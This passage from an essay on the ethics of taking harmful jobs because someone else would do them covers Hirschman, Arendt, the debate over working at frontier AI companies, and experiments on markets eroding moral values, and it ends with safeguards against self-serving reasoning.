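The economist Albert Hirschman took up Thomson's account in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He argued that colleagues can discount a dissenter whose objections they can predict, and that a dissenter who will obviously never resign has given up his strongest means of influence. He also explained why such people often stay longer as an organisation gets worse. A customer can escape the effects of a bad product by no longer buying it, but an official who leaves a government that is waging a disastrous war still has to live in the country and the world that the war affects. As the policy becomes more dangerous, he grows more afraid of what will happen without him and finds it harder to leave.

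Hirschman thought people mostly use this reasoning to excuse opportunism, but he didn't dismiss it. When a government can cause a catastrophe, it may be useful to have some sensible people still inside when the crisis comes, even if they have put up with a great deal to be there. A Vietnam official who stayed silent for years and then helped to prevent a nuclear war would have been right to stay. But he would have thought and behaved in much the same way if the crisis had never come.

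Hannah Arendt, the political theorist, had less sympathy for people who stay. In her 1964 essay "Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship", she wrote that "those who choose the lesser evil forget very quickly that they chose evil". She argued that the Nazi government had deliberately used the lesser evil to accustom officials and the public to crimes. It introduced measures against the Jews gradually, and people went along with each one because refusing would supposedly make things worse, until nothing worse was possible.

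An official who compares each proposal only with the next worst one can keep finding a lesser evil to support, however far he has moved from anything he would once have accepted. In a letter of April 1942, for example, when the deportation of Jews was well under way, Schlegelberger proposed that people who had two Jewish grandparents and could still have children should choose between sterilisation and deportation. This was arguably milder than deporting all of them. A former head of Hitler's chancellery told the tribunal that the proposal had involved no compulsion, because the victims had a choice.

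Arendt was describing a dictatorship, and her observation does not hold in every case. Goldstone worked within an unjust statute without getting used to it, and he later became the first chief prosecutor of an international war crimes tribunal. But the process Arendt described can happen without anyone planning it. An ordinary company can also take many small steps, each of which looks minor to people who have accepted the one before.

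Colleagues add to the pressure. In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), 80,000 Hours says that some of the people it consulted advised against such jobs because employees may change their minds under the influence of those around them, for reasons they would not endorse. The advice is based on people's impressions, without figures for how often employees' views change or by how much. Colleagues may be right, and a newcomer may learn from them. But employers tend to recruit and keep people who believe in the work, so she will hear one side much more often than the other. Pay that rises with length of service has a similar effect.

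Even a moderate chance of drifting can undo the case for taking a job. Suppose the arms engineer would do 80 units of harm if she kept her scruples, her replacement would do 120, and there is an 80% chance that the company would find a replacement. If she refuses, the expected harm is 96 units. If she accepts and keeps her scruples, she prevents 16 units. But if there is a chance *c* that she ends up working just as her replacement would have done, the expected harm of accepting is

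80 × (1 − *c*) + 120 × *c* = 80 + 40 × *c*.

This passes 96 when *c* is 0.4. An applicant who is a third less harmful than her rival on her first day should therefore turn the job down if she thinks she is more than 40% likely to become like him. Most people would estimate their own risk at well below 40%, but many of the officials Thomson knew presumably would have too.

### The dispute over frontier AI companies

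People who worry that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe disagree over whether to work for the frontier AI companies, which build the most capable systems. 80,000 Hours thinks some jobs there, such as those in safety research and information security, may be among the best ways to reduce the risk, partly because insiders have access to better models and more information. It advises people to avoid most of the other jobs unless they greatly trust the company's leaders. It gives the replacement defence little weight, partly because whoever gets the offer is probably better at the work than the runner-up, as with Sophie's petrochemical job, and partly because high salaries and fast hiring suggest the companies are short of talent.

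A post on the EA Forum, *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, is more pessimistic about safety work. Its author doesn't expect one more researcher to make a company much more likely to develop AI safely, even one who resists the incentives to conform.

In October 2026 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio appealed directly to employees in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He accepts that insiders have more information and resources to bring about change, but thinks their safety work is not slowing a dangerous race enough. He also rejects the companies' own version of the replacement defence, that each must reach the most powerful AI first because only it will use the technology morally. He thinks none of them is prepared to build it safely. He admits that he once believed what he needed to believe to continue his own research.

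Jacob Coxon, whom Bengio quotes, resigned from Anthropic in September over fears of human extinction, according to *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Coxon described colleagues who had accepted that the race was happening and thought the best they could do was make their own work as safe as possible. Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team shortly before, to join an organisation that evaluates AI companies from outside. Benton argues in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety, which limits what staff at any one of them can achieve.

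Others have tried to use their influence without leaving. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that senior staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed Coxon's warning. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. The signatories said that each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Both sides therefore agree that competition limits what an employee can change, but they disagree about whether safety staff can still do enough from inside to justify helping the companies at all.

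### What moderating from inside requires

An applicant who plans to do less harm than her replacement should be able to name the decisions she would make differently. Goldstone could have named one, because the statute let the court decide whether to order eviction. An applicant who can name only a general wish to be a good influence probably has less discretion than she imagines. She should also find out who could take those decisions away from her, as the chief justice did with the emergency cases. 80,000 Hours has heard of AI companies encouraging applicants for risk-reducing roles to try out for other roles. Someone who wanted the job because of the original role would lose her reason for taking it if she switched.

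She also needs to decide before she starts what would make her leave because, by Hirschman's argument, the case for staying will seem more convincing as things get worse. A useful limit is specific enough for somebody else to tell when she has reached it. "I will resign if I have to draft a law that punishes people by race" would have required Schlegelberger to resign by April 1941, whereas "I will resign if I am no longer doing any good" might have let him stay for ever. To guard against a series of small steps, she could also set a date to compare the work with what she agreed to, and show the comparison to a friend who doesn't work there.

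Someone who keeps to fixed limits may leave just before the crisis in which she could have done the most good, the possibility that made Hirschman hesitate. She could allow herself an exception for a specific, imminent disaster that she has the power to prevent. But an exception for any situation in which the organisation might get worse without her would cover nearly every case in which she ought to leave.

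Setting a limit is of little use to someone who can't quit when it is reached. 80,000 Hours advises employees of AI companies to stay financially and psychologically ready to quit, and to keep friends whose incomes don't depend on the company. Being able to leave also gives an employee more influence while she stays, because her superiors have to take a threat of resignation seriously. If she does resign, her departure is more useful as a warning when she can explain her reasons publicly. Until May 2024, OpenAI made this harder by using financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company.

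Most people who rely on the less-harm version are employees who lack Schindler's control over the work, and the more they need the job, the harder it is for them to leave. George might join the laboratory intending to slow its work, then find within a year that he cannot do so openly and cannot afford to be dismissed for trying.

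## Using the defence to excuse self-interest

George needs the laboratory's salary, and he also has to judge whether the replacement defence applies to him. Most applicants for contested jobs are in this position. They stand to earn more if they decide that the defence applies, and they can't easily check the facts that would settle the question, such as who came second and how that person would have behaved. According to the self-interest objection, an applicant should therefore trust her own verdict much less than the logic of the argument would suggest.

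The objection concerns how often an interested person would accept the defence when its premises are false. It doesn't imply that the defence is invalid or that people who use it are lying. Suppose the defence holds for 30 of every 100 contested jobs. A neutral judge recognises all 30 and wrongly accepts the defence for 7 of the other 70, so she is right in 30 of the 37 cases where she accepts it, or 81%. Applicants who want the salary also recognise the 30, but talk themselves into accepting the defence for 35 of the other 70, so they are right in 30 of 65 cases, or 46%. These figures are invented, but they show how wanting the salary can make a sincere conclusion about as likely to be wrong as right.

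Experience rarely corrects the mistake, because an engineer who takes the missile job never sees what her replacement would have done. The less-harm version of the defence also lets her think of a well-paid job as a service to its victims.

This problem is one reason 80,000 Hours advises against seriously harmful jobs by default, since a simple rule doesn't depend on the applicant's own calculations. The objection is weaker against someone like Engels, who hated his job and spent the money on his cause.

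### Mice, markets and repetition

Economists have tested whether people behave worse when they can tell themselves that someone else would do the same. In the best-known experiment, reported in *Morals and Markets* (2013), Armin Falk and Nora Szech offered people in Bonn money to let a mouse die. The mice were surplus research animals that laboratories would normally have killed, so a participant who refused the money saved a real mouse.

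Legal Planet's *On our reading list* (2013) describes an experiment in which participants could let a mouse die in exchange for money. Some decided alone whether to accept €10, others bargained in pairs, and a third group traded in a market with seven buyers and nine sellers. When deciding alone, 45.9% accepted the €10, while in the market 75.9% let the mouse die for that amount or less.

In a University of Bonn announcement, *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), Falk and Szech suggested that traders could excuse themselves by thinking that someone else would buy or sell if they didn't. Szech added that markets made little difference to how people traded morally neutral goods, because nobody needed an excuse. But the excuse was only partly true of this market, which had nine sellers and seven buyers. If a seller refused to trade, one of the two spare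 sellers might have made the sale instead. A buyer who refused would have saved a mouse if the other six were all trading.

Other economists doubted that the market was responsible. In Falk and Szech's experiment, people deciding alone made one choice, while traders had ten rounds and counted as willing if they accepted €10 or less in any of them. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, separated the effects of the market and repetition in an experiment with 666 participants. A deal gave two people up to 20 Swiss francs to share but cancelled a 60-franc donation that would have paid for a leprosy patient's surgery in India. Some participants bargained and others decided individually, either once or ten times. Comparing one individual decision with ten rounds of bargaining, as Falk and Szech had done, produced a similar gap, but Bartling and colleagues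 concluded that repetition, not the market, had caused it.

Ziegler and colleagues, whose vaccine markets gave the most direct evidence on replacement, later found that both mattered. They counted how many people cancelled a €1.50 vaccine donation in return for €1.50 or less.

| | In the first round | At least once in four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 49% | 59% |
| Trading in a market, one unit each | 62% | 89% |

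The first-round gap is only marginally significant, so the market's effect on people who decide once is fairly uncertain. Repetition also matters in careers, because a recruiter may call every year, and someone who would refuse nine times out of ten needs to accept only once to end up in the job.

In these comparisons, a trader who held back could often still reduce the harm, so none of them isolates replaceability. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, varied replaceability directly. In the baseline, each participant chose between money and the life of one mouse. In the main condition, groups of eight chose simultaneously, and all eight mice died if even one person chose the money. Significantly more people chose the money in the groups than in the baseline.

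A group member's choice changed the outcome only if the other seven all refused. If each of them accepted at the 45.9% rate from the earlier experiment, the chance of that was 0.541⁷, or about 1.4%. Refusing would then save an expected 8 × 0.014 mice, or about a tenth of a mouse, compared with a whole mouse in the baseline. Someone who cared only about the difference she made could consistently refuse the money when deciding alone and take it in a group. The result therefore shows that people respond to being replaceable, but not that they are deceiving themselves.

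### When any trader could be replaced

Ziegler and colleagues created a market in which the excuse was nearly true. Each market had five buyers and five sellers, and every trade cancelled a donation of four doses of measles vaccine, worth €1.50. The profit that a buyer and seller could share fell from as much as €3.80 on the first trades to €0.20 on the last.

The researchers ran markets with a one-unit limit, markets with no limit, and a third kind in which each person could trade three units and could still reduce the total by holding back.

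| Market | Share of possible trades completed | Participants who tried to trade for a shared €0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| One unit per trader | 75.5% | 16% |
| Three units per trader | 78.3% | 32% |
| No limit, so anyone could be replaced | 99% | 83% |

Most of the 83% cared at least somewhat about the vaccines. When the participants in the unlimited market decided alone, only 9% would cancel a donation for €0.20. Among the half who had placed a higher value on the donations, 72% still tried to make the least profitable trades, compared with 94% of the other half. In each unlimited market, the last three trades earned the traders €0.60 in total and cost the charity €4.50.

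If self-interest had distorted the traders' view of the facts, we would expect them to have overestimated how many others would trade. To check this, the researchers asked 41 spectators, who saw the same information but couldn't trade, to make the same predictions. The traders predicted slightly more trading than the spectators did, but the difference was not statistically significant. Both groups correctly expected many people to trade.

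In a further test, the researchers changed traders' beliefs about how many others would trade. Before one of the later trades, they showed some participants the results of an earlier session in which an average of 8.5 traders had been active at that point, and showed others a session in which nobody had. The second group expected about 3.7 fewer people to trade, and those in it who had to make the first offers were 26 percentage points less likely to trade. Their behaviour depended partly on the filling premise, as it should if they were using the argument honestly. But this also means an employer can probably get more people to accept a job by telling them somebody else will take it.

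On average, participants rated cancelling a donation for €1 as socially inappropriate, and about equally so after all three kinds of market. This suggests that people in the unlimited market still thought others would disapprove of such trades when they made them. However, participants earned a bonus for matching the most common answer in their session, so the ratings reflect what they thought other people would say. Some may privately have considered the trades harmless.

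Trading also affected people afterwards. In the two markets where participants could each trade several units, they valued a €1.50 donation about 20 cents less than they had before trading. They also overestimated how selfish their peers were. Something similar could happen in an industry where most people have accepted the replacement defence. A new employee sees colleagues doing the work, concludes that they don't mind it, and never learns that many of them reasoned as she did.

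### Social norms and ready-made excuses

Clear disapproval may make the excuse less tempting. Bartling and Özdemir (2023), in *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, tested whether people act more selfishly when a competitor would otherwise take the opportunity. They concluded only that their data were consistent with a clear social norm limiting the effect of the excuse. In a 2017 version with the same title, they wrote more definitely that people did not use the excuse when a norm classed the selfish action as immoral, but were more inclined to act selfishly when there was no such norm.

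If this is right, we should expect the excuse to do most damage in contested jobs. Nearly everyone condemns contract killing, but people disagree about oil companies and arms manufacturers, so an applicant can usually find respectable people who agree with either decision. However, the vaccine markets show that a norm isn't always enough. This may be because the norm there was fairly mild, since participants on average rated the trades close to "somewhat" inappropriate.

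The excuse may also work when somebody merely suggests it. *Consumption Choices and Policy Preferences under Social Interdependence* (Holzmann, 2026) reports an experiment that Holzmann and Alexander Danzer ran in early 2025. They surveyed 2,414 people, chosen to represent German adults, and analysed 2,408 responses. Participants made three hypothetical choices between a cheaper product and one with lower carbon emissions, such as between an €85 flight from Munich to Paris and a €110 train journey.

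The control group saw only prices and emissions. A second group also saw background facts, such as that other people were facing the same decision. A third saw these facts and a replacement excuse, such as "if you don't take the flight, someone else might take it instead". A fourth saw the facts and a waste excuse, such as that the seat might otherwise stay empty. The table gives changes from the control group in percentage points.

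| Cheaper, higher-emission choice | Control group | Facts only | Replacement excuse | Waste excuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cotton shirt | 36.3% | +4.6 | +7.2 | +12.2 |
| Apples from New Zealand | 22.5% | −0.8 | +1.9 | +8.2 |
| Flight | 29.5% | +3.6 | +6.7 | +12.4 |

The replacement excuse made people significantly more likely to choose the shirt and the flight, but not the apples. A preliminary draft, *Excuse My Behavior* (Danzer and Holzmann, 2025), estimated somewhat smaller effects of 5.4 points for the shirt and 5.5 for the flight. Even in the later version, the excuse did not have a significantly larger effect than the facts alone. This isn't surprising, because those facts already hinted at replacement, but it means the experiment provides only weak evidence that the excuse itself changed anyone's mind.

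The result is more troubling than its size suggests, for two reasons. First, although the purchases were imaginary, the researchers carried out one choice for real for a fifth of the participants. Those who had picked the flight received the €25 price difference, while those who had picked the train triggered a donation to reduce carbon emissions. Nobody else could make that choice for them, so the excuse was irrelevant to the only real consequence. Second, the two excuses rest on opposite assumptions, one that another passenger wants the seat and the other that nobody does. Yet both made people more likely to choose the flight, as we might expect if they were glad of any reason to take the money.

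Participants had guessed on average that 53% of others would choose the flight, but only 35% did. In a follow-up one to two weeks later, the researchers told a randomly chosen half of the returning participants what others had chosen. This barely changed their purchases, although no money depended on them this time.

In a separate experiment, Holzmann found that people don't always exploit their own replaceability. A first buyer could purchase all the available products or leave some for a second buyer. Total purchases were higher than with a single buyer, but mainly, it seems, because second buyers took what was left, not because first buyers expected this and bought more themselves. First buyers made little use of the filling premise, although it was often true.

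### From small trades to jobs

All of these experiments involved small, anonymous choices. The vaccine traders were students with an average age of 21, who spent less than two hours in a laboratory and often competed for a few cents. A job lasts for years, and the holder's friends and family know about it. Their knowing might make people more careful than they were in the experiments. But a salary is a much stronger motive than €0.20, and a person who spends years in a job has more need to believe that it is justified. We can't tell from the experiments which influence would be stronger.

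These studies also show very little about the less-harm version of the defence. A vaccine trader's replacement cancelled the same donation, so nobody could claim to be trading to limit the damage. The nearest evidence comes from Schneider and colleagues' gun job, where even the more scrupulous workers usually didn't reduce the harm.

The 83% figure also doesn't measure how many people deceive themselves. A trader who knew that eight others were waiting to make the trade was right that refusing would save no vaccines. She could have donated her ten cents to the same charity, leaving it slightly better off than if she had refused. Someone who rejects the difference-only premise can still say that she shouldn't have traded, but the experiment can't settle that moral disagreement.

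An argument becomes an excuse when a person would act the same way without it, or uses it only when it benefits them. The studies give some reason to suspect this. In the German survey, people seem to have responded to an excuse that had no bearing on the real outcome. Applicants also have more room for convenient guesses than the vaccine traders had, because the traders knew the rules and could watch one another, while an applicant has to estimate the job market and a stranger's character. So the traders' accurate predictions give little reason to trust an applicant's.

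### Safeguards

One test is to ask whether you would take the job at ordinary pay. Suppose the missile job pays $90,000 and the engineer's best harmless alternative pays $70,000. If she says she wants the job to keep out a more dangerous engineer, that reason would be just as good at $70,000. If she would turn it down at that salary, preventing harm is not enough to explain her choice. The test is useful because contested work tends to pay more. But it doesn't work on someone who relies on the no-difference version, since she can admit that she wants the money and claim only that the harm gives her no reason to refuse it. Someone who plans to donate the extra $20,000 should instead be asked whether she would still want the job if the employer sent that money straight to the charity. It is also easy to give a flattering answer about a salary nobody has offered. Even someone who sincerely passes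 the test might do so because she wants the prestige or finds missiles interesting, and she could still be wrong about her replacement.

A second check is whether she applies the same discount to the good she does. Suppose the job would involve 100 units of harm and 40 units of good, because rescue aircraft use some of the company's guidance systems, and she thinks an equally capable replacement is 95% likely. If she discounts only the harm, she counts 5 units of harm and 40 of good, and the job looks clearly worthwhile. If she discounts both, she counts 5 units of harm and 2 of good, and taking the job makes things slightly worse. This check catches people who consider their replacement only when counting the harm. It doesn't test whether the 95% is correct, and it can fail when the harm and the good need different discounts. Another engineer might do all the routine weapons work but never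 think of adapting the system for rescue flights, and hardly anyone would match a large donation from her salary. An applicant who wants the job can invent such differences, so she should be able to say what her replacement would leave undone and why.

An outside judge who gains nothing from the decision can help with that figure. She should assess the facts and leave the moral question to the applicant. She could find out how long the last vacancy stayed open, how many qualified people applied, and which decisions the holder of the post is free to make. This would expose an applicant who had invented a zealous rival or assumed a queue of candidates that didn't exist. In the vaccine markets, a judge would have changed little, because the traders and the spectators made similar predictions. She is likely to be more useful when the facts are harder to see, but then she may have to rely on the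 applicant and the employer, who may both want the same answer. An applicant can also keep asking people until one agrees with her. She could prevent this by choosing the judge before she has an offer and letting the judge decide whom to call.

Outsiders may also be poor at noticing how people use one good deed to excuse something else. *A little good is good enough* reports an experiment in which people who bought towels used organic cotton as an excuse to behave less morally elsewhere. When the researchers asked uninvolved people to guess the buyers' choices, they did not predict this.

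If the engineer promises to donate everything she earns above $70,000, she has much less financial reason to believe the defence. The promise works best if she makes it before she investigates her replacement, so that she has less to gain from what she finds. If she refuses, donating was probably not her real reason for taking the job. A public pledge lets other people notice if she stops giving, but she may still break it when she takes on a new mortgage. A legally binding pledge could force her to give away money she needs if her child falls ill. A reputation for generosity is also a reward, and she may feel that her donations entitle her to be less careful about the weapons. The pledge also doesn't show that the employer would have filled the post without her.

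The engineer can use a written condition for leaving to guard against drift after she accepts the job and to test the prediction that justified taking it. If she expects to do 20 units less harm than her replacement, she should write down how, for example by blocking sales of the guidance system to two particular governments within 18 months. If the sales go ahead, she has learned that she doesn't have the influence she claimed. Writing the condition in advance also means that she doesn't have to decide afresh every year, which matters if repetition wears people down, as Bartling and colleagues found.

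The obvious weakness is that she decides whether she has met the condition, at a time when leaving would cost her a salary. She may decide that a delayed sale counts as a blocked one, or that the next contract matters more. Such excuses are harder to make if the outside judge has a copy of the condition and the authority to say whether she has met it. She could also deposit several months' pay with the judge, who would give it to charity if she stayed on after failing. Even then, she could choose a condition that was easy to meet. Blocking two sales proves little if her replacement would have blocked them too, so the judge should ask whether that is likely before she signs.
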